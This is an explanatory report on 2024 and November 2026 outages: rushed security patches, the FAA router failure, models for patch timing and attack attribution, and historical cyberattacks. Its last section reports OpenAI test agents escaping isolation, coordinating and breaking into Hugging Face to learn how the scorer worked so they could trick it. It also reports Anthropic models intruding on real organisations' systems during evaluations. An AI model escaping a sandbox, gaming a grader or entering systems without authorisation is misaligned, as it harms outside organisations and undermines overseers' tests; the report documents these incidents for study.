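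This absence is weak evidence that AI with direct control of a grid would be safe. If hardly any grid company has given AI that much authority, there have been few opportunities for it to fail.

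## When a security fix causes the outage

AI can also contribute to an outage without controlling any equipment. AI tools are finding large numbers of security flaws in ordinary software, and companies are rushing to patch them before attackers find them too. A patch changes a working system, so like any other update it can introduce a fault. Engineers are more likely to miss the fault when they spend less time testing, and the patch can then cause an outage even if no one ever attacks the system.

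### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known security update to cause an outage is older than this rush. CrowdStrike sells software that looks for intruders on its customers' computers, and it regularly sends out files that describe new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how:

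1. In February 2024, the company released a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20.
2. The test rules and the first real ones had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning that any value would do. The software never looked for the missing input, so nothing went wrong.
3. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. An automatic checker approved the rule because it also assumed that there would be 21 inputs.
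4. The software tried to read the 21st input and read memory beyond the end of the list. It was running in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer.

The file held configuration data rather than program code, and CrowdStrike describes this kind of content as separate from its AI models. The failure was therefore similar to the misconfiguration that Gartner describes, but did not involve AI. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that Linux and macOS computers did not use the file, so a company that had some of these kept at least part of its equipment working.

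TechTarget quotes Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and government agencies. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurance company Parametrix, gives the most widely cited loss estimate. It covers direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, except Microsoft. The average loss ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The worldwide loss must have been higher, since the estimate leaves out smaller companies and most of the world. The estimate is also rough, as Parametrix published it only five days after the outage.

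Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many policies had low limits and large deductibles. Another risk modelling company, CyberCube, estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

CrowdStrike now releases each of these files to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. It pauses at every stage to collect data and withdraws the file if problems appear. Customers can choose where and when to install the files. CrowdStrike also added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list.

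A staged release would very probably have prevented the worldwide outage. CrowdStrike's earlier tests all used the wildcard, so repeating them for another month would not have revealed the fault. But the released file crashed a computer the next time Windows sent a common type of notification, so a trial on a few hundred machines would have revealed the fault quickly.

### More flaws than before

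Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes once a month. The table shows some of the counts that the Chinese article *同比增 1860.32%* (IT之家, 2026) reproduces from the technology site BleepingComputer.

| Month | Flaws fixed, 2025 | Flaws fixed, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 | 0.7 |
| April | 126 | 165 | 1.3 |
| July | 130 | 622 | 4.8 |
| September | 86 | 974 | 11.3 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 | 8.2 |
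| November | 63 | 1,235 | 19.6 |

Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 1,093 flaws fixed in November, excluding 142 in Microsoft's Edge browser. It also reports that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find so many. The twentyfold increase over November 2025 overstates the change, because that month was unusually quiet. The increase was about twelvefold over the 2025 monthly average of about 100 flaws.

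Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that companies disclose. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026). Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that about 95,000 flaws had received official numbers this year, while CISA had added 217 to its list of exploited ones. That is 1.4% on VulnCheck's figures and 0.2% on Ivanti's. Both percentages are minimums, because victims may not notice an attack and criminals may start using a flaw months after its disclosure.

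These counts do not measure how fast companies can test fixes. Microsoft combines many fixes in one Windows update, so a twelvefold rise in flaws does not mean twelve times as many updates to test, although each update changes more code. The evidence that testing has fallen behind comes mainly from people in the industry. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports security experts' warnings about the strain on staff who must test updates before installing them. In the same Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried, Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the company A Security, said that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". He sells security services, but Bank of America's hiring supports his account. Forlini reports that the bank hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff,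 to patch flaws that Anthropic's AI model Mythos had exposed.

### The causes given for the November 2026 outages

In November 2026, many people blamed rushed patches for the series of failures in the United States. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had given members of Congress the same explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeats the claim but says that her own publication has not verified it.

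The organisations' own explanations differ. The table's main sources are Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* and, for Marriott, ConsumerAffairs' *Apple, Marriott, and Schwab report outages*. It leaves out the air traffic failure, which officials traced to a new router.

| Organisation | Cause it gave | Reported link to a security patch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A defect from July, extra traffic and missing server capacity | None |
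| Workday, 13 November | A test of its disaster recovery site | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Claims by politicians and unnamed sources |
| United Airlines, 16 November | None | None |
| NSA, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Claims by a senator's office and unnamed sources |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None |
| Marriott, 17 November | An unspecified technical problem | None |

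Microsoft has given the fullest account. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the defect came from a fix to the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's email and office services. Microsoft introduced the fix gradually over several weeks from July rather than rushing it out, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests missed the defect because they mostly used less powerful machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

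About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic safeguard moved traffic from the Teams messaging service onto these servers. Nearly 14% of their capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. When American demand peaked, servers began to fail, and their traffic overloaded the others too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% stopped responding in less than two hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft has ruled out an attack and the use of AI tools as causes. The published accounts do not describe the July fix as a response to a security flaw.

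The outage lasted almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled operations and that the Anderson Economic Group, a US consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion. Adding this estimate to Parametrix's figure for the CrowdStrike outage, or ranking the two, would be misleading because Parametrix counted only certain large American companies.

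Workday, which provides personnel software, caused an outage while testing its preparations for one. Services at its backup site connected to the live databases, and the company shut customers out to protect the data. A protective measure again caused an outage, but nobody was repairing a flaw, and a backup site protects against fires and floods as well as attackers.

The evidence on JPMorgan is harder to assess. The bank blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Neither statement gives the purpose of the release. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to the "banking outages". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the disruption to the side effects of a vaccine, which suggests that he also blamed a patch. But Radar Online's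 *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026) notes that the bank has not confirmed that a patch was the cause. TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026) reports that the federal bank regulator plans an investigation, which may settle the question.

The plural "banking outages" is also doubtful. Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* reports that, according to a JPMorgan spokesperson, other banks had slowed down only in transactions with JPMorgan. If so, a single bug at JPMorgan disrupted payments at several other banks.

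Warner's office also linked the NSA's failure to patching, and a congressional source described it to Fox News as ordinary patching. That is compatible with the agency's own statement about scheduled maintenance, but routine patches are not necessarily rushed, and the agency has not said that AI found the flaws. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so his office and the newspaper's unnamed sources may be relying on the same conversations, in which case they are not independent evidence.

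Apple's update could have been a security patch, but the company has not said so. United and Marriott have published too little to judge. The rushed-patch explanation is therefore plausible for JPMorgan and the NSA, possible for Apple, and contradicted by the detailed accounts from Microsoft and Workday. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, is "fairly confident" that the push to fix flaws was the main cause of the series of outages, but she told ABC News that there was "no smoking-gun explanation", according to WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*.

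### How long to test a repair

A company with a new patch has to choose between two risks. While it tests the patch, attackers can use the flaw, but if it installs the patch immediately, the patch may cause an outage. A simple model shows how the best waiting time depends on these risks. Let:

- *h* be the probability per day that an attacker exploits the flaw;
- *A* be the loss from a successful attack;
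- *q* be the probability that an untested patch causes an outage;
- *k* be the rate at which testing finds faults;
- *F* be the loss from a failed patch.

If the company tests for *t* days and then installs the patch everywhere, its expected loss is:

C(t) = h·t·A + q·F·exp(−kt)

The attack term grows by *hA* every day. The outage term shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly, because testing finds the obvious faults early. The company should keep testing as long as another day reduces the outage term by more than it adds to the attack term. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two are equal:

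hA = kqF·exp(−kt), so t* = (1/k)·ln(kqF / hA)

If this is negative, the best waiting time is zero.

The following figures are invented. Suppose *q* is 2%, *F* is $10 million, *A* is $20 million and *k* is 0.5 a day, which means that each day of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk. If *h* is 0.1% a day, then *kqF* is $100,000, *hA* is $20,000, and:

t* = 2 × ln(5) ≈ 3.2 days

If *h* is 0.5% a day, *hA* is also $100,000. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the company should install the patch at once. The table shows the expected loss for several waiting times.

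| Days of testing | Expected loss if *h* = 0.1% | Expected loss if *h* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $141,000 | $221,000 |
| 3.2 | $104,000 | $360,000 |
| 7 | $146,000 | $706,000 |
| 14 | $280,000 | $1,400,000 |

Even at the lower attack rate, two weeks of testing is worse than none. The best waiting time grows much more slowly than *F*, the loss from a failed patch. If *F* were ten times as large, as it might be for a grid company that would have to restart a region's grid, the best waiting time would rise from 3.2 to 7.8 days.

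The model's weakest assumption is that testing eventually finds every fault. Microsoft's defect went undetected through several weeks of gradual release and more than three months of normal use. Suppose 40% of faults appear only under conditions that no test reproduces. Testing can then reduce only the other 60% of the risk, and the best waiting time at the lower attack rate falls to 2 × ln(3), or about 2.2 days. The company should test for less time, even though its patches are more dangerous than it thought, because each extra day of testing removes less risk.

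It also has to limit the damage from the faults that remain. A rollback mechanism like the one Gartner recommends for AI may not be enough. IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) describes Microsoft's plans to divide its servers into smaller groups so that a failure in one is less likely to spread.

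### Repairing at once or in stages

The case for installing a security fix immediately is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw. One of the flaws Microsoft fixed in November let criminals steal a scrambled form of a user's login credentials through Outlook. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) reports that Jack Bicer of the software company Action1 advised companies to install that fix for every user immediately, starting with administrators.

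For other flaws, the argument depends on how quickly attackers can turn a patch into an attack. A patch shows which code the vendor changed, so an attacker can study it to find the original flaw. This used to take skill and time, which gave companies a few days to test. Google now warns that attackers use AI to scan updates and build attacks from them without human involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. If they can do so within hours, *h* rises almost as soon as the vendor publishes the patch, and companies lose those days of relatively safe testing. However, the warning does not include how often such attacks succeed, which the model requires as an input.

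Supporters of staged release can reply that attackers have used only a small fraction of disclosed flaws. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs on Security in October that only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on CISA's list this year, and that companies should patch those first. By then Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. A company that treats them all as emergencies repeatedly takes the risk of an untested patch, mostly to close flaws that nobody is known to have used. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and if every company followed the same list, attackers could move to the neglected ones.

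Staged release also does better in the model than either installing everywhere at once or waiting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company installs the patch on 1% of its machines immediately and on the rest a day later, unless the first group fails. At the higher attack rate, the day's delay costs about $100,000, and the risk of a faulty patch in the first group adds an expected $2,000. If the trial reveals every fault, the total is about $102,000, compared with $200,000 for installing the patch everywhere at once. Staged release stays cheaper if the trial catches more than about half of the faults. Such a trial would have caught CrowdStrike's fault but probably not Microsoft's.

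This calculation assumes that the loss from a bad patch is proportional to the number of machines that receive it. That is reasonable for office computers but not for a controller that can disconnect a whole region, which should not be in the first group to be patched. The calculation also assumes that the attack rate stays at 0.5% a day. If AI gave attackers a 5% chance of exploiting a new flaw on the first day, the delay would cost $1 million, and even a perfect trial would not be worth it.

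Operators can sometimes avoid this choice by making the flaw harder to reach. A power company that cannot safely patch a controller this week may be able to block outside connections to it, after checking that the controller works without them. If this halved the attack rate in the first example, the best testing time would increase by 1.4 days, to 4.6 days, and the expected loss for any given waiting time would fall.

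## How to tell an accident from an attack during an outage

Operators usually have to respond to an outage before they know its cause. Restoring service too early may let an attacker shut the system down again, but searching for intruders when there was no attack keeps customers waiting unnecessarily. The US government faced this problem on 13 November 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departing flights in the country.

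### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The contractor L3Harris Technologies owns and runs the network that carries radar data and radio calls between US air traffic control sites. It was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre, and routers from 2001 with newer devices. (A router directs data across a network.) FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December what went wrong at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his account:

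1. On 21 October, a technician tried to install a new device, failed and suspended the work.
2. He tried again on 13 November. The main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, and the device could not configure itself properly.
3. He "forced it through".
4. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which spread across the network.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* quotes the FAA's technology chief, Rebecca Guy, as saying two sites were making a thousand connections every four to five seconds. A modern network could easily handle that rate of 200 to 250 a second, but the FAA's equipment was decades old. The other site was in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had installed a similar device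 three weeks earlier. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

The ground stop lasted from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. Some frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and every aircraft in the air landed safely. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the stop didn't directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Some news reports put cancellations above 18,000, but The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* uses that figure for all disrupted flights.

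Officials and L3Harris explained the failure differently as the weeks went by:

| Date | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin | New security patches appeared to have overwhelmed the routers |
| 14 November | Bedford | A faulty installation, a faulty configuration or a bad router |
| 16 November | Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | The new router flooded old Cisco equipment |
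| 30 November | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| 1 December | Bedford | A bad installation on a faulty fibre line |
| 2 December | Duffy | L3Harris configured the router wrongly, which created a loop of data |

The first three explanations in the table come from McCrory's *Nationwide FAA ground stop lifted as White House rules out ‘nefarious act’*, The Tribune's *Don't believe so* and Burke's *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (2026). If Mullin had been right, this would have been another outage caused by a security fix, but none of the later explanations in the table mentions patches. The others are more alike than they seem, because they all start with the equipment upgrade.

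The main dispute is over who made the mistake. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the device's maker, Juniper Networks, says the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that HPE also denies that the device is a router and that HPE is the manufacturer L3Harris has asked for a software change. Duffy agrees that the equipment was sound and calls the outage "our vendor's error", meaning L3Harris's. Bedford told the House that three elements had combined to expose a design flaw nobody had noticed. These accounts can all be true, because one device can follow a wrong setting exactly and another can react badly to the result.

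Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had brought down the network when 68 earlier ones had not, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. The fibre fault is one possible answer, but 68 successes are also weaker evidence of a safe procedure than they seem. If each installation had a 1-in-70 chance of causing a flood, all 68 would still go well about 38% of the time.

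The FAA's analysis was still preliminary in early December. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he also accused the company of withholding its network logs from the day of the ground stop. L3Harris says FAA officials began reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November.

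Some people suspected the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, because the agency had extended it to all 22 centres only three days before the failure. According to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, SMART analyses schedules, weather and traffic and gives recommendations to people, who make the decisions, so it is advisory AI. The FAA ruled it out on the evening of the ground stop (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*), although nobody yet knew the cause. Later evidence supports the FAA, since blocking two network sites ended the trouble and no published account connects SMART to either of them.

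### Whether officials could exclude an attack

On the first night, Mullin told reporters that there was "zero evidence" of a cyberattack and also that "we're not ruling out anything", according to The Signal's *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 5 hours* (2026). In January 2023, when an FAA computer failure last grounded flights nationwide, the White House also reported no evidence of a cyberattack while the agency was still looking for the cause, according to *FAA lifts ground stop as some flights resume in US* (Moon, Gonzalez and Chalfant, 2023). The FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files.

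Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, objected to companies' denials of a cyberattack during the November outages. If they don't know the cause, he asked in the Los Angeles Times, "how do you know it's not a cyberattack?" *Flights, banks, and email keep going down*, an article in Tom's Guide, instead advises presuming an accident until there is evidence of hacking.

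Probability helps to show what is right in each position. ENISA's telecoms record for 2024 contains 15 malicious incidents out of 188, or 8%. Suppose an outage begins and the only thing anyone knows is that it belongs to this group. The odds of an attack are then 15 to 173. Now suppose investigators find something ten times likelier to appear in an attack than in an accident, such as an administrator's login from an unfamiliar country. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by ten:

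- new odds = 150 : 173
- probability of an attack = 150 / (150 + 173) ≈ 46%

So even fairly strong evidence of an attack leaves an accident slightly more likely, which is the best argument for presuming an accident. But a 46% chance of an attack is far too high to ignore, and one more independent clue of the same strength would raise it to about 90%.

Rogers asks about the opposite case, in which investigators have looked for signs of an attack and found none. They can lower the probability of an attack without knowing what caused the outage. How far depends on how likely they were to find signs of an attack if there had been one. The table starts from the same 8% and assumes that accidents never leave false signs of an attack.

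| Chance that investigators would have found an attack by now | Probability of an attack if they have found nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 0.4% |

A finding of "zero evidence" may mean very little after a few hours but be nearly conclusive after three weeks of work on the logs. Mullin's caveat on the first night was justified. By 15 November officials had more information, because intelligence and law enforcement agencies had compared their findings and seen no chatter or "footprints" typical of a cyberattack. Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*, reports that Duffy still did not rule out an attack and accepted that the FBI might find something.

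The 8% is only illustrative here, because it describes European telecoms companies, whose losses to malicious actions that year came from arson and cut or stolen cables rather than hacking. An analyst who started from the 37% malicious share reported for European incidents across several sectors would estimate an 85% chance of an attack from the same suspicious login. The FAA's own history is too short to show which starting figure is right. The United States has had three nationwide ground stops since 2001, and the only one that followed an attack was on 11 September 2001, when the cause was obvious.

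### Whether so many outages could be a coincidence

The ground stop came a day after Microsoft's email failure and a few days before trouble at JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple. T.J. Marlin, chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". Stuart Madnick of MIT said he could not rule out coincidence but would bet against it (Jones, 2026, *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day*).

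Whether they are right depends on how often large outages normally happen. If they happen independently at an average rate of λ a week, the number in any week follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seven or more is:

P(7 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁶/6!)

With an average of one outage a week, the chance of seven or more in a given week is about 0.00008, or once in 12,000 weeks. With an average of two a week, it is about 0.0045, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about one in five.

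The number of outages is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times counted six, while *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) counted eight. The table shows how much the count and the average rate affect the chance of at least one such week in a year.

| Average per week | Six or more | Seven or more | Eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Two | 58% | 21% | 6% |
| Three | 99% | 83% | 46% |

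The right row depends on how large an outage has to be to count. The table also understates the chances, because it counts only fixed calendar weeks. The November outages ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, and a cluster starting on any other day would have alarmed people just as much. If any seven-day period counts, the chance of seven or more outages within one such period during the year rises from 0.4% to about 2% at an average of one outage a week, and from 21% to about 59% at two a week.

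The assumption that outages are independent is doubtful too. If many companies are rushing to install patches, or depend on the same supplier, some weeks will be much worse than others. Suppose nine weeks out of ten average one outage each and the tenth averages five. The overall average is only 1.4 a week, but the probability of seven or more in any given week is 2.4%, nearly 40 times what it would be at a steady 1.4. The chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 71%.

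Journalists also look harder for outages once a few have made the news. United Airlines' problem lasted about an hour and a half and might have been a local story in a quiet month. Jones's list includes customers of four banks, although a single bug at JPMorgan may account for all of them. Outages have also clustered before. João (2026), in *The Internet Brief #2*, notes that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare all had major outages within a month in late 2025.

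Even convincing evidence that the failures were not a coincidence would not show that an attack caused them. Marlin himself concluded that they might share a vendor, an update or a dependency such as AI. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, suspects that AI-assisted searches for flaws and the resulting patches were a common factor, although he told WGCU's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) that there was no evidence of a single shared patch. Rodney Gullatte Jr., a hacker whom companies hire to test their defences, told The Epoch Times that this was "definitely a cyber attack", but the article gives no technical evidence for his view beyond the pattern of failures.

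### Evidence that separates the two

Investigators can get further by examining one outage closely than by counting several. Four kinds of evidence are especially useful, though each can mislead.

| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests an attack | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change logs | An authorised change just before the failure | A change that no employee can explain | An intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee |
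| Timing | The failure starts during maintenance or at peak demand | Unconnected systems fail in the same minute | An attacker can wait for maintenance, and copies of one bad update can fail together |
| Traces of access | Only normal logins | Unfamiliar logins, deleted files or changed passwords | Attackers can erase logs, and some devices keep none |
| Reversing the change | Service returns and stays up | The trouble comes back by another route | An overloaded system can fail again without an attacker |

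The change log and the timing both point to an accident in El Dorado. Suppose an authorised change comes just before half of all accidents but only one attack in twenty. Finding such a change then divides the odds of an attack by ten, lowering its probability from 8% to 0.9%. The network also recovered after L3Harris blocked the two sites, which fits an accident.

Amarillo is harder to explain. Its device had run for three weeks before it began flooding the network at the same time as the one in Arkansas. The first flood may have triggered the second, since the devices were similar and on the same network, though two distant devices misbehaving together could also look like an attacker's command. Hanson notes that L3Harris's statement of 30 November mentions neither site. L3Harris has both devices at its laboratory in Florida, with FAA staff present, and testing them could help. If engineers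 can recreate the flood with the same settings and a faulty line, it can be explained without an attacker.

None of this would rule out sabotage by the person doing the work, because a saboteur's change would also appear in the log as authorised. Duffy said officials did not believe the technician had tried to sabotage the network. The failed attempt in October supports that view, since a saboteur would have had little reason to stop and come back three weeks later.

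At the smaller Polish heat plant, the company first blamed a maintenance contractor for the stopped turbine, which shows the risk of relying on timing alone. The changed passwords were better evidence, because a maintenance mistake was unlikely to lock the staff out of their own controllers.

The length of an outage is a weaker clue. Krebs argued that a ransomware attack on United would have lasted about a day and shown a screen demanding payment, and that a destructive attack by a state would also have lasted longer than United's outage did. He is probably right about ransomware, but the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off electricity for only six hours. Accidental outages can also be long. Madory (2026), in *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure*, used network traffic to time Microsoft's November outage at almost 18 hours, and found that repeated connection attempts by users' software delayed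 the recovery. An operator whose repairs keep failing may therefore suspect an attacker when the cause is email programs trying to reconnect.

Krebs added that people would probably not notice espionage at all. An attack that same week supports his point. João describes how someone used a flaw in Optimizely, a tool for testing web pages, to put malicious code on the websites of more than 178 organisations in one day, without causing an outage like the ones in the headlines.

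### The cost of each mistake

If an operator mistakes an attack for an accident, staff may restart equipment while the intruder still has access, which can destroy evidence. Other companies with the same weakness also get no warning. Mistaking an accident for an attack prolongs the outage and draws engineers away from the real fault. If officials publicly blame a foreign state for an outage caused by something like a badly installed router, they could also start a diplomatic crisis.

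These costs differ so much that one probability can justify caution in one decision and not in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a network for intruders before restoring it costs $10 million in extra delay, and that restoring it with an intruder inside would cost $200 million. The check is worth doing whenever the probability of an attack exceeds:

10 / 200 = 5%

At 8%, the operator should check, although an accident is more than eleven times as likely. For a public accusation, the figures might be reversed. If naming a real attacker a day earlier saves $10 million and a false accusation costs $200 million, officials should wait until the probability exceeds:

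200 / (200 + 10) ≈ 95%

Given these figures, presuming an accident is sensible in public statements but can be dangerous in a control room. In November the government took roughly this approach. It brought in the NSA, the FBI and CISA and tested the network before letting flights depart, while telling the public that it had seen no sign of an attack.

Checking for intruders before restoring service is harder to justify when the outage endangers people. If a hospital's ventilators lost power, patients could die during a four-hour search, so staff would have to restore power first and look for an attacker afterwards. An operator can reduce the risk of losing evidence by keeping copies of its logs on a separate system, where neither an intruder nor a hurried restart can erase them. Separate copies would also help after an accident. The FAA and L3Harris were still arguing about access to the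 logs nearly three weeks after the ground stop, and an independent copy would have let the FAA start reading them without asking its contractor.

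## Cases that are neither plain accident nor plain attack

Some incidents are hard to classify even when investigators know exactly what happened. Four questions help: who meant harm, who acted deliberately, who or what searched for a way past the defences, and whose error made the failure possible. For the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the answer to the first three is the intruders, and for a mistyped relay setting it is nobody. For several well-known incidents, the answers are mixed.

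### Colonial Pipeline, NotPetya and Stuxnet

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel the US East Coast uses. On 7 May 2021, it found a ransom note on its business computers. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked the company's files, but there was no sign that the group had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline. Colonial itself shut down the pipeline in case the malicious software spread, and began restarting it five days later. By then thousands of petrol stations had run dry, partly because drivers were panic buying.

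DarkSide meant to harm Colonial but probably not the drivers. It said afterwards that it only wanted money. That claim is self-serving but believable, because the shortage led the US government to pursue the group, which claimed within days to have disbanded. The operator shut the pipeline down deliberately but without malice. ENISA's method would still count the shutdown as a malicious action, like the ransomware case in which a trust service provider disconnected its own systems. But that label obscures the useful lesson that Colonial might have kept the fuel flowing if it had been sure that its business network could not infect its control systems.

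The company's own error also let the criminals in. Joseph Blount, then its chief executive, told the US Senate that the criminals had used an old remote-access account, which needed only a password and which the company believed was inactive. Criminals often enter through an operator's misconfiguration, as the intruders at the Polish wind farms did through default passwords. A wrong relay setting can black out a town by itself, but the forgotten account would not have interrupted the fuel supply if nobody had been looking for accounts like it.

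NotPetya was malicious software that began to spread in June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The software looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, then travelled through the internal networks of multinational companies to the Danish shipping line Maersk, the US drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

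The people who released NotPetya meant to harm Ukraine, but it is doubtful that they meant to harm Rosneft. After its release, the software could spread only in a few fixed ways and could not change its methods when those failed. For Maersk, it was therefore more like CrowdStrike's faulty update than like the intrusion in Poland, where the attackers adapted to the defences they met. The classification also affected insurance claims. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of whom refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not apply.

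Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was an attack that its makers disguised as a malfunction. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Centrifuges often break down anyway, so the staff could blame bad parts or their own mistakes. Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted building it. It was a plain attack by the four questions, since its makers intended harm and planned it in detail. But anyone compiling a record of failures at Natanz in early 2010 would probably have attributed the losses to faulty equipment.

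### AI agents that broke in without instructions

Someone meant harm in each of those attacks. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed break-ins in which apparently nobody did.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an AI agent has to break into a target program and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but had left out many of the safeguards in its public products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that its models were responsible.

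Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They gained nothing by it because, according to OpenAI, most of them already had the right answer by cheating, and the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

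In their written reasoning, some agents noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while others called it "clearly unethical" and took no part. Such reasoning is better evidence than a confession that a model writes afterwards, though it may still be inaccurate about what produced the behaviour. The records were also too long to read by hand, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. However, the victim's side agrees with OpenAI that there was no malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

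OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner that provided the test environment had left the connection open. The models got in by basic means such as weak passwords, and mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. As with NotPetya, one attack reached a company that nobody had targeted.

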